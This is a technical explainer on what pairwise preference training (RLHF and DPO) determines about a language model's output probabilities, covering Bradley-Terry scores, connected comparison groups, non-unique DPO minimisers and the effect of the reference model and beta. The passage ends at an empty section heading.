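# What pairwise preference training determines about a language model's output distribution

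## Output distributions, preference pairs and identifiability

Pairwise preference training adjusts a language model using judgements that compare two responses to the same prompt. A person or another model marks the better response, and an optimiser then changes the language model's weights so that responses like the preferred ones become more probable relative to responses like the rejected ones. Developers of chat assistants usually do this after pretraining the model on a very large text corpus and training it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate model of the judgements, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips that step. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when DPO appeared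 in May 2023, and that they needed until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work.

Both methods change the probabilities of all the responses a model could give, but each judgement compares only two of them, so it is not obvious how much of the trained distribution the judgements determine.

### Probabilities of whole responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine draws the next one. The probability of a complete response is the product of these steps, which is also how Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, define it. For a response y of three tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ to a prompt x:

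π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂)

If the three factors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.18. The model's output distribution is the set of these probabilities, one for each possible response. Papers that use reinforcement learning terms call it the policy and write it as π. Most of what follows concerns one prompt at a time, so the notation often omits the prompt x.

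The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so if some rise, others must fall. Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual reinforcement learning algorithms directly lower the probability of a bad response only if the model samples it during training. Otherwise its probability falls only indirectly, because other responses have become more likely or because the model generalises from similar text.

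"Uncertainty" here means the spread of the output distribution over responses, not hedging phrases in the text, such as "I am not sure", or doubt about what the model's weights should be. The standard measure of spread is entropy, the average of -log π(y) over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms, four responses with probability 0.25 each give an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If one response has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

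Entropy over responses counts "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different outcomes, so a model can put nearly all its probability on one answer and still have high entropy because the wording varies. For questions with a right answer, it often makes more sense to group responses by meaning, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) does, and look at the distribution over the groups.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether a model's answers are correct. Calibration is the agreement between the probability a model gives to answers and how often those answers are correct. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) defines it by grouping cases with the same confidence. A calibrated model is correct on 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 0.7. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its distribution is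 correspondingly spread out.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that records which one an annotator preferred, but not by how much. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers sample both responses from the model after supervised fine-tuning and show them to human annotators. One dataset in its experiments, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two responses and a label.

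To get from labels to numbers one needs a model of how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r (in work on language models, its reward) and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ - r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z))

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, so the difference of two scores is the log-odds that the first response wins. If annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the score difference is log 3, about 1.10. Doubling the difference to 2.20 gives odds of 9 to 1 and a win rate of 90%.

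If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C nine times out of ten, even though nobody has compared A with C. This inference is convenient, but it may be wrong. *Lecture 8* of the same course warns that human preferences drift during labelling and depend on context and framing. For complex material, they can also be intransitive (A over B, B over C, C over A), and no assignment of scores can reproduce such a cycle.

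The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no win rate.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs first. Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which amounts to minimising the average of -log σ(r(y_w) - r(y_l)), with y_w the winner and y_l the loser of each pair. The reward model then supplies a score for any response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

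average of r(y) under π - β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref, the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves the variety of the model's responses.

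This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = sum over all y of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The proof starts by dividing the objective by -β, which turns the task into minimising the average, under π, of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The denominator sums to Z over all y, so dividing it by Z gives a probability distribution, q. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ q) - log Z. Since log Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = q, the optimum is q. *EXACT* (2026) notes that the objective is strictly concave in π whenever β is positive, which also rules out a second optimum.

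Suppose three possible responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, B has score 1.10, the others score 0, and β is 1. Since exp(1.10) is about 3, the unnormalised weights are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, which sum to Z = 1.6. The optimal policy therefore assigns probability 0.31 to A, 0.56 to B and 0.13 to C. B wins 75% of comparisons against A but is only 1.8 times as probable, because it began at 0.6 times A's probability and training multiplied that ratio by 3.

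Adding a constant to all three scores would multiply every weight and Z by the same factor, leaving the policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that if two rewards differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt, they give the same win rates and the same optimal policy.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the solution as a generalised form of Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood. This interpretation is helpful as long as the second factor is treated as only a pseudo-likelihood. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose. Here it contains β, which the developer chooses, so the formula alone gives no reason to treat the spread of the resulting distribution as a rational degree of belief about anything.

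Papers use different conventions for β. In the formulas above, a smaller β lets the same scores move the policy further. Zhao and colleagues put 1/β in front of the penalty, which makes their optimum proportional to π_ref(y) exp(βr(y)), so a smaller β moves the policy less. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the same inverse convention but calls the parameter γ. A β of 0.1 in the DPO literature corresponds to 10 in these papers. Readers can tell which convention a paper uses by checking whether the reward in the optimal policy is multiplied or divided by the parameter.

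### Deriving the DPO loss

The exact solution is hard to use because its normalising constant, Z, is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. In one toy experiment, Zhao and colleagues limited responses to two tokens so that they could compute the exact total probability of a set of bad outputs, and they still had to go through roughly 50,000 cases for a single prompt.

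Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on preference pairs without ever computing Z. Lambert lays their argument out in four steps.

1. Solve the RLHF objective for its optimal policy. This is the formula above, π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
2. Turn the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging yields r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
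3. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z, and the subtraction removes it: r(y₁) - r(y₂) = β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) - β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).
4. Choose the policy that makes the observed labels most probable, which means minimising the average of -log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) - β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

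The last expression is the DPO loss. The log-ratio of a response, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), measures how far training has raised or lowered the response's probability relative to the reference. Computing the loss for one pair requires the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser under both the policy and the reference.

The example with A, B and C illustrates the cancellation. In the optimal policy, the log-ratio of B is log(0.5625/0.3) = 0.63 and that of A is log(0.3125/0.5) = -0.47. Each is lower than the response's score by log Z = 0.47, so their difference, 1.10, equals the difference between the scores. The loss is then -log 0.75 = 0.29 on a label that favours B over A and -log 0.25 = 1.39 on a label that favours A. If three labels in four favour B, the average loss is 0.56, and any other difference between the log-ratios would make it higher. Minimising the average loss therefore fits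 the win rate, even though each label records only which response was preferred.

The derivation showing that DPO and RLHF are equivalent assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that Bradley-Terry describes the labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows what can happen when the first assumption fails, using three responses and a policy with one adjustable parameter. With 5, 5 and 50 comparisons on the three pairs, DPO produced a wrong ranking and a lower average reward than the untrained policy. With 10 comparisons on each pair, both failures disappeared, so the result depended on how often each pair was compared. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives what minimises the loss when Bradley-Terry is false, and finds that DPO and RLHF may then arrive at very different policies. Real networks cannot represent every distribution and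 real annotators are inconsistent, so the derivation is best treated as an ideal case.

### Identifiability

Suppose someone measures only differences in height. Anna is 5 cm taller than Ben, and Ben is 10 cm taller than Carla. Heights of 180, 175 and 165 cm fit these measurements, and so do 170, 165 and 155 cm. More accurate or repeated measurements would give the differences more precisely but would still not determine anyone's height. Measuring the actual height of any one of the three would determine the other two. A second group whose members have not been compared with these three would need its own height measurement.

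Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, different values of it always generate different distributions of data, so that enough data would determine it. In the example, the differences within each family are identifiable but the heights are not. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies the idea to preferences by asking whether an infinite, exhaustive dataset would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one.

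The appendix of *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that pairwise comparisons identify Bradley-Terry scores only up to an additive constant. Identifying them to that extent requires comparisons that link all the items together.

Whether such a gap matters depends on what one wants to compute. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, under which the ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit infinite data equally well lead to the same result in the intended use. The additive constant is harmless when RLHF uses one reward function for all responses in its objective, because the optimal policy is the same for every value of the constant. A separate unknown constant for each of two unlinked groups of responses would not be harmless, because raising all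 of one group's scores moves probability towards that group. DPO has no separate reward function, and several different policies can minimise its loss.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) replaces the assumption that the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward. In its model, they equal that difference times an attention factor, plus a default for each pair that is independent of reward. A win rate of 75% could then come from a reward difference of 1.10 with an attention factor of one and no default, or from equal rewards and a default of 1.10. For any reward function, some set of defaults reproduces the observed win rates exactly, so neither more labels of the same kind nor a larger reward model resolves the ambiguity. Plain Bradley-Terry gives a unique answer here only because it sets every default to zero and every attention factor to one.

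### What the data fix, what training picks, and what one wanted

When a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, annotators might prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" in 95% of comparisons. Three questions about a model trained on these comparisons are easy to confuse.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the data fix the log-odds between the two answers at 2.94. Given a choice of π_ref and β, this also fixes the ratio of their probabilities. The data contain no information about "Melbourne" or about a reply that asks which Australia is meant. These results follow from the mathematics, so more computing power does not change them.

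The finished model's probability for "Melbourne" depends on the reference model, the form of the loss, how the network generalises and when training was stopped. Two teams can therefore train on identical labels and get different probabilities without either having misread the data.

The figure of 95% describes annotators' choices between two texts. Whether it is also a good target for the model's output probabilities depends on the developer's purpose. A developer who wants calibration wants the probability of "Canberra" to match how often the model's answers at that level of confidence are correct, and checking this requires an answer key. For a prompt that asks for cat names, the aim might be variety. For a contested political question, it might be to match the shares of opinion in some population.

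There is reason to think the answer is often no. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even where accuracy improves. But that evidence concerns whole training pipelines, so it doesn't by itself show that preference comparisons cause the damage. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* finds overconfidence after instruction tuning, which doesn't require preference pairs.

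## Working out which probabilities the comparisons fix

Suppose that annotators compare a fixed list of response pairs for one prompt, labelling each pair until its win rate is exact. Suppose also that the win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent any distribution. No real training run has data this good, so if the labels don't determine some feature of the output distribution here, they won't determine it in practice either, and it will depend on something else.

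### Connected groups of responses

Let s(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The DPO loss on a label favouring response i over response j is then -log σ(s(i) - s(j)). The average loss for the prompt therefore depends on the policy only through the differences s(i) - s(j) between compared responses.

If i wins with probability p, the best value of the difference is log(p/(1 - p)), the log-odds that i wins. Because the win rates fit Bradley-Terry, some set of scores has differences equal to all of these log-odds. One policy can therefore minimise the loss on every pair at once, however often annotators compared each pair. Removing the logarithms gives the ratio of the two probabilities at the minimum:

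π(i)/π(j) = π_ref(i)/π_ref(j) × (p/(1 - p))^(1/β)

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, prove this formula and build a training method on it.

Ratios multiply along a chain of comparisons, so if A:B is 4:1 and B:C is 3:2, then A:C is 6:1. The comparisons form a graph in which each response is a point and each compared pair is joined by an edge. The data fix the ratio between any two responses connected by a path, and a set of responses connected in this way is called a connected group.

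No path connects two different groups, so the comparisons don't fix the probabilities in one group relative to those in another. Doubling the probability of every response in one group adds β log 2 to each of their s values and leaves the differences within the group unchanged. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that multiplying every π(y) by the same positive constant leaves the DPO objective unchanged. When the graph has several groups, each can have its own constant, and the only restriction is that all the probabilities must sum to one.

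So one can write the probability of a response y in group k as

π(y) = M_k × q_k(y)

where M_k is the group mass, the total probability of group k, and q_k(y) is the response's share of that mass. The comparisons fix every share. They leave the masses free, apart from the requirement that these be positive and sum to one, so m groups leave m - 1 free numbers. Counting confirms this. A distribution over n responses has n - 1 adjustable numbers, a group of n_k responses fixes n_k - 1 ratios, and the groups together fix n - m of them, which leaves m - 1.

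A response that nobody has compared forms a group of its own, and nearly all of a language model's possible responses are in such groups. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, a prompt that occurs only once has one pair of responses, so its labels can fix only the ratio between those two responses' probabilities. If the model could give only a million different responses to that prompt, specifying all their probabilities would take another 999,998 numbers.

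Bong and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that in ranking problems, a disconnected comparison graph leaves open the order of items in different groups. The gap is wider in preference training, because a disconnected graph leaves open how often the model gives one kind of response at all.

### Entropy between groups and within them

The same split applies to entropy. Since log π(y) = log M_k + log q_k(y), averaging -log π(y) over the policy's responses gives the chain rule of entropy:

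total entropy = entropy of the group masses + sum over k of M_k × (entropy of q_k)

The comparisons fix the entropy of each q_k. They do not fix the first term, nor the weights M_k in the second.

Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and β is 1. Annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time and are evenly split between C and D. Nobody has compared A or B with C or D. The ratio A:B is then (0.4/0.3) × 3, or 4:1, and C:D stays at its reference value of 2:1. The distribution within {A, B} has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and the one within {C, D} has an entropy of 0.92 bits.

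The total mass of {A, B} can be anything between 0 and 1. Three of the policies that minimise the loss are these:

| Mass of {A, B} | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) | Rate at which C would have to beat B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.560 | 0.140 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.66 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.660 | 0.330 | 1.00 | 99.8% |

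All three policies have an expected loss of 0.56 on the first pair and 0.69 on the second. The last column gives, for each policy, the win rate that would make it the optimal RLHF policy. Choosing a group mass is therefore equivalent to guessing the result of a comparison that nobody made.

The second policy has less than half the entropy of the first and looks much more confident, but annotators agreed equally strongly in both cases. As the mass of {A, B} varies over its whole range, the entropy takes every value from just above 0.72 bits, when {A, B} has nearly all the probability, up to 1.82 bits, when its mass is 0.47. The reference model's entropy is 1.85 bits, so these labels force entropy down by only 0.02 bits, and any larger fall depends on the group masses.

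Adding a comparison between B and C fixes all four probabilities. If annotators are evenly split between these two as well, the ratio B:C stays at 3:2. The four probabilities are then in the proportions 12:3:2:1, or 0.667, 0.167, 0.111 and 0.056, with an entropy of 1.40 bits. This is the only policy that minimises the loss, and it gives the group {A, B} a total probability of 0.83.

In RLHF, the same gap is the unknown constant difference between the scores of groups that no comparisons link. The reward model still gives this difference a value, and the policy optimiser uses that value as if the comparisons had determined it.

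### One minimiser or many

Two papers on DPO seem to directly contradict each other on this point. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the DPO loss can have many minimisers, only one of which is the optimal RLHF policy. Kim and colleagues argue that probability ratios uniquely identify the optimal policy, and that a family of losses, including DPO's, recovers it.

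The non-uniqueness proof concerns a response y* that never appears in any pair. Hong and colleagues show that if the loss then has a minimiser at all, it has more than one. With β set to 1, the log-ratios r(y) of any policy must satisfy

sum over all y of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) = 1

because each term is just π(y). The proof assumes a unique minimiser and derives a contradiction from a second function that satisfies this equation and makes the labels equally likely. One way to get such a function is to subtract log 2 from every log-ratio except that of y*, which halves all the other probabilities, and to give the freed probability to y*. If y* had probability 0.1, the other responses fall from 0.9 to 0.45 in total and y* rises to 0.55. No difference across a compared pair has changed, so neither has the loss. In the terms used above, y* is a connected group with one member.

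Kim and colleagues start from the ratio formula. For a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, they define a data ratio, which is the probability that the label would go the other way divided by the probability that it goes this way, and a model ratio

R = [π(y_l) π_ref(y_w) / (π(y_w) π_ref(y_l))]^β

Training then matches the model ratio to the data ratio. Kim and colleagues' method, Bregman preference optimisation, measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function h, this is the gap at the data ratio between h and its tangent drawn at the model ratio. The data ratio is unknown, but they rearrange the divergence into a loss that requires only the sampled labels. One choice of h gives log(1 + R), which is the DPO loss in another notation, and another gives R² - 2/R. In the example, A beats B three times out of four, and both losses have their lowest average at R =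 1/3, which makes A:B equal to 4:1.

The step from ratios to a unique policy relies on completeness, the property that a distribution's probability ratios (its concrete score) identify the distribution. This property holds if the ratios link every response to every other. The labels in the example supply only the ratios 4:1 for A:B and 2:1 for C:D, which do not link A or B to C or D.

Kim and colleagues' optimality theorem has one stated condition, sufficient model capacity. Under it, the policy that minimises the divergence is the policy that minimises the DPO loss. But the divergence is an average over the pairs that the data distribution produces. If none of those pairs links {A, B} to {C, D}, every policy in the table brings the divergence to zero and minimises the DPO loss. In that case, the theorem establishes that the divergence and the DPO loss have the same set of minimisers, but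 not that the set contains only one policy.

The problem remains when ratio matching is applied to tokens instead of whole responses. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply it to each token of the winning and losing responses and claim to recover the optimal policy, again assuming sufficient model capacity. At the first token, both responses have the same prefix, the prompt, so the ratio formula has its usual form. Once the responses diverge, the formula compares tokens that follow different prefixes and gains an extra weight. In one version of the method, this weight is Z for the losing prefix divided by Z for the winning one, where each Z is a sum over every token that could come next. The labels cover only the tokens that occur in the two responses, so they don't determine these sums. Nguyen and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate log Z.

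An earlier result by Calandriello and colleagues reconciles most of this. In their setting, a distribution μ generates both responses in each pair independently. They show that if Bradley-Terry holds, the optimal RLHF policy minimises the DPO loss for any μ, and is the only minimiser if μ gives every response a positive probability. If μ gives some responses zero probability, there are infinitely many minimisers. The paper constructs them by multiplying the optimal policy's probabilities for the responses μ can produce by any number α between 0 and 1, and distributing the remaining probability over the other responses in any way. When α is close to 0, the minimiser almost never produces any response that annotators saw, including the ones they preferred.

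Independence matters in this theorem because when the two responses are drawn independently from μ, every pair has a positive probability of appearing. In the four-response example, each response occurs in the data, but A is always paired with B and C with D, so the minimiser is not unique. For the minimiser to be unique, the pairs must link all the responses. Not every pair has to be compared, since the chain A-B, B-C, C-D was sufficient.

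Much of the dispute arises because "unlimited data" has two meanings. The uniqueness claim is correct if it means an unlimited supply of new pairs from a language model that samples from its full distribution. Every response then has a positive probability of appearing, because the softmax function that produces token probabilities never outputs exactly zero. If it means ever more labels on a given list of pairs, the non-uniqueness claim is correct. Any real dataset is a finite list, and a response with a reference probability of 10^-30 will not appear in it. Common sampling settings that discard the least likely tokens also give most responses a probability of exactly zero, so even an endless supply of pairs leaves some probability masses free. Hong and colleagues' description is the relevant one for someone training a model on an existing dataset.

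Some of their other claims need qualification. Besides unsampled responses and disconnected graphs, they list a third cause of multiple minimisers, in which every response is paired only with a single shared winner. But a graph of that shape is connected, so the win rates fix every ratio if the shared winner sometimes loses. If it never loses, the loss has no minimum at a finite score, which is a different problem that belongs with one-sided labels.

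Hong and colleagues also propose the Infinite Preference Model and prove that it always has a unique best fit. It models the probability that people would prefer response y to all other responses at once as exp(r(y)) / (sum over all possible responses y' of exp(r(y'))), where r is the reward. The proof assumes that only finitely many responses have any chance of being the best, and that every other response has a reward of minus infinity. It also assumes that the full distribution of best responses is known, which is a different and much richer kind of data than pairwise labels. In practice, the method approximates that distribution by adding responses from other prompts to each pair as negative examples. These add information that the annotators' comparisons did not contain.

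The evidence so far suggests, but does not establish, that trained models are affected. Hong and colleagues trained a model with DPO and then measured the log-ratios of responses taken from other prompts. Such responses are almost certainly terrible answers, so the optimal RLHF policy would lower their log-ratios far more than those of the losing responses in the dataset. DPO did not lower them substantially more. This would be expected if the labels leave those log-ratios free, but stopping training early could produce the same pattern.

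A second piece of evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who fine-tuned the open model Pythia 2.8B to generate dialogue and found that several of their losses gave both a higher win rate and higher entropy than DPO. In theory, all of these losses have the same minimisers. Kim and colleagues attribute such differences to limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation, and they show that h changes how heavily each pair counts in a training step. The free group masses are another possible explanation, since different losses could lead training to different minimisers even if optimisation were perfect. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

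### Models with shared parameters

So far the policy has had a separate adjustable probability for each response, which is called the tabular case. In a neural network, each weight affects many responses, so training on A and B usually changes the probabilities of C and D too. A language model can therefore have fewer free numbers than the comparison graph implies.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) provides a way to work out how many probability ratios the comparisons fix. For a pair e = (i, j) and a model with parameters θ, let u_θ(e) be the difference s(i) - s(j). The DPO loss for that pair depends on the model only through this difference. The pairwise sensitivity vector g(e; θ) is the gradient of u_θ(e), so it lists how fast the difference changes with each parameter. A small change v in the parameters changes u_θ(e) by about g(e; θ) · v. If this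 product is zero for every compared pair, the labels give no information about v, at least while v is small. If the sensitivity vector of an uncompared pair is a weighted sum of the vectors of compared pairs, the data fix that pair's ratio too.

In the tabular case, the vector for the pair A-B has β in the position for A, -β in the position for B and zeros elsewhere. Adding the vectors for A-B and B-C gives the vector for A-C, which is the chain rule for ratios. No combination of the vectors for A-B and C-D gives the vector for B-C. The rule therefore reproduces the connected-group result.

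Shared parameters can change the answer. Suppose that training can change the reference model in the four-response example only by multiplying the weights of all responses with a certain feature, such as an opening apology, by one common factor. If only A has the feature, fitting the 75% win rate over B multiplies A's weight by 3. The weights become 1.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probabilities are 0.667, 0.167, 0.111 and 0.056. These are the same probabilities as with the extra comparison between B and C, even though this example doesn't include that comparison.

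Now suppose that A, C and D have the feature and B does not. The same labels give weights of 1.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125. This policy also fits every label exactly and is the only minimiser in its class, but {A, B} now has a mass of 0.625 instead of 0.83, and the entropy is 1.75 bits instead of 1.40. Sharing parameters made the answer unique in both cases, but the answer depended on the choice of feature, so a unique minimiser is weak evidence that the labels determined the distribution.

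Large networks have far more freedom than a model with one parameter. The sensitivity vectors of the 170,000 pairs in Anthropic's collection span at most 170,000 independent directions, while Pythia 2.8B has 2.8 billion parameters. This count applies only to small changes around one setting of the weights, because the vectors change as the weights do. Many of the remaining directions may also have no noticeable effect on any probability. Still, given the size of the gap, shared parameters are unlikely to remove all the freedom.

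Han, Goyal and Ma developed the sensitivity vector to help choose which pairs of responses to send to annotators. Because labelling responses costs more than generating them, they propose generating a large pool for each prompt and labelling only selected pairs. For labels that follow Bradley-Terry, one comparison of a pair contributes p(1 - p) g gᵀ to the Fisher information, the matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. A pair thus contributes a lot if its outcome is uncertain and sensitive to parameters that other pairs determine imprecisely. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the optimal one, and these bounds depend on the choice of pairs only through one such information matrix. In experiments on synthetic data, IMDb film reviews and Anthropic's collection, their designs needed fewer labels than common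 ways of selecting pairs.

These guarantees do not cover the free masses of responses outside the pool. Han, Goyal and Ma define H as the space spanned by the sensitivity vectors of all pairs that could come from the generated pools, and they assume that the parameters differ from their true values only in directions within H. They therefore treat every direction that no candidate pair could reveal as already known. This is the usual harmless convention for the constant that one can add to all the scores of a prompt, but it is a substantial assumption about the probability of responses outside the pool.

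### Weak links

A connected comparison graph fixes every probability ratio in the limit of unlimited labels, but with limited labels, an identifiable ratio can still be very uncertain.

If annotators label A-B and C-D 10,000 times each in the four-response example, but B-C only ten times, with B and C winning five each, the B-C log-odds will be poorly estimated. The standard error of an estimated log-odds from N labels is 1/√(N p(1 - p)), which is about 0.02 for each of the two large comparisons and 0.63 for B-C. An approximate 95% interval for the B-C log-odds extends 1.24 in each direction, a factor of about 3.5 in the odds. The estimated mass of {A, B} is 0.83, but the labels are consistent with a mass from 0.59 to 0.95 and an entropy from 1.04 to 1.78 bits. Even with more than 20,000 labels, the spread of the distribution is almost as uncertain as it would be without the B-C link. This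 calculation uses β = 1. Errors in the log-odds are divided by β when converted to log-probabilities, so β = 0.1 would make them ten times as large.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, give a bound that covers graphs of any shape, under conditions that include a limit on the gap between the best and worst scores. They treat the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a resistor of one ohm. Ten comparisons of the same pair are ten resistors in parallel, with a joint resistance of 0.1, and successive links in a chain add up. With high probability, and up to a constant factor, the error in the estimated score difference between items i and j is at most

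√(R_ij log n) + (log n)²/λ₂

for n items. Here R_ij is the effective resistance between i and j, and λ₂ is the spectral gap, a measure of how well the graph as a whole hangs together that falls to zero when the graph splits into separate groups.

In the example, the resistance between A and D is 0.0001 + 0.1 + 0.0001, nearly all of it from the ten comparisons in the middle. Another 10,000 labels on A-B would reduce the total only from 0.1002 to 0.10015, while ten more on B-C would roughly halve it. A developer who wants to know how probable one group of responses should be relative to another should therefore collect labels on comparisons between the two groups.

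The theory also gives an estimate of how many random comparisons a large pool of responses needs. If each pair is compared with the same probability, a random graph of n items tends to become connected when that probability exceeds log n / n. For 100 responses to one prompt, this is about 4.6%, or about 230 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Han, Luo and Xu show that the largest error over all pairs goes to zero if the smallest comparison probability exceeds this threshold by another logarithmic factor, however uneven the comparisons are otherwise. This result holds as n grows, so it is only a rough guide for a pool of 100, and it doesn't help with a dataset that has one pair per prompt.

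Links between very different responses also take more labels to estimate, because a comparison carries information in proportion to p(1 - p), where p is the probability that one side wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0099 when one side wins 99% of the time, so estimating the log-odds equally precisely takes about 25 times as many labels in the second case. Bong and Rinaldo account for this in their analysis by counting a lopsided comparison as a weaker edge. They also cite Lester Ford's 1957 condition that a unique finite estimate exists only if, however one divides the items into two sets, some item in the first has beaten some item in the second. If the only link between two groups is ten comparisons that all go the same way, the groups are connected in the graph but the condition fails.

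Bong and Rinaldo prove that with d items and n comparisons, the condition fails with probability at most 2/√d if the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information is at least 2 log d / n. For 10,000 items, that bound is 2%. The eigenvalue requirement is hard to meet when the graph must connect sensible answers to gibberish, because annotators will almost never prefer the gibberish. Misestimating the tiny probability of one nonsensical response hardly matters, but there are vastly more nonsensical responses than sensible ones, so small errors in the same direction can add up to a large total probability.

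## Choosing the reference model and β

The comparisons fix the ratio between two linked responses only once the developer has chosen a reference model and a value of β, and these choices can affect the ratio more than the labels do. For a preferred response w, which wins with probability p, and a rejected response l to the same prompt, the ratio from the previous section is

π(w)/π(l) = π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) × (p/(1 - p))^(1/β)

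The optimal RLHF policy has the same ratio, because Z cancels when one divides the policy's probability for w by its probability for l. The policy's log-odds are therefore the reference's log-odds plus 1/β times the annotators' log-odds.

### What the formula does to a 75% preference

Suppose that w and l are the only responses the model can give, and that annotators prefer w 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. The policy's probability for w is then:

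| π_ref(w) | π(w) at β = 1 | π(w) at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.998 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99998 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.9999998 |

When β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the policy matches the annotators' 75% preference, which is odds of 3 to 1. At β = 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10, so training multiplies the reference odds by 3^10, or 59,049. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each favoring the preferred response by 3 to 1, would have the same effect.

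When annotators prefer two responses equally, the preference odds are 1. Every power of 1 is 1, so the policy keeps the reference odds whatever β is. If the reference model produces one cat name 99 times as often as another and annotators consider the two equally good, the trained model will still produce the first name 99 times as often.

The reference model often assigns very different probabilities to two responses, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. If one response has ten more tokens than another, each with probability 0.5, and the two are otherwise equally probable, the longer one is 1,024 times less probable under the reference model. At β = 1, annotators would have to prefer the longer response more than 99.9% of the time for training to make it the more probable one. At β = 0.1, they would have to prefer it more than two thirds of the time, because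 the preference odds of 2 to 1 are raised to the power 1/β, and 2^10 is 1,024.

A small β therefore lets the labels override incidental differences in length and wording, but it also magnifies sampling error. Suppose that people are evenly split and a developer collects 100 labels on the pair. The standard error of the log-odds is 0.2, so a 55 to 45 result would be unremarkable. With that result, training at β = 1 raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's by a factor of 1.2. At β = 0.1, the standard error grows to 2 nats (units of natural logarithm), and the same result raises the relative probability by a factor of about 7, which turns an even split in the reference model into 88% against 12%. Reducing the error to 0.2 nats at this β would take 10,000 labels on that pair.

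### When the best fit ranks the rejected response higher

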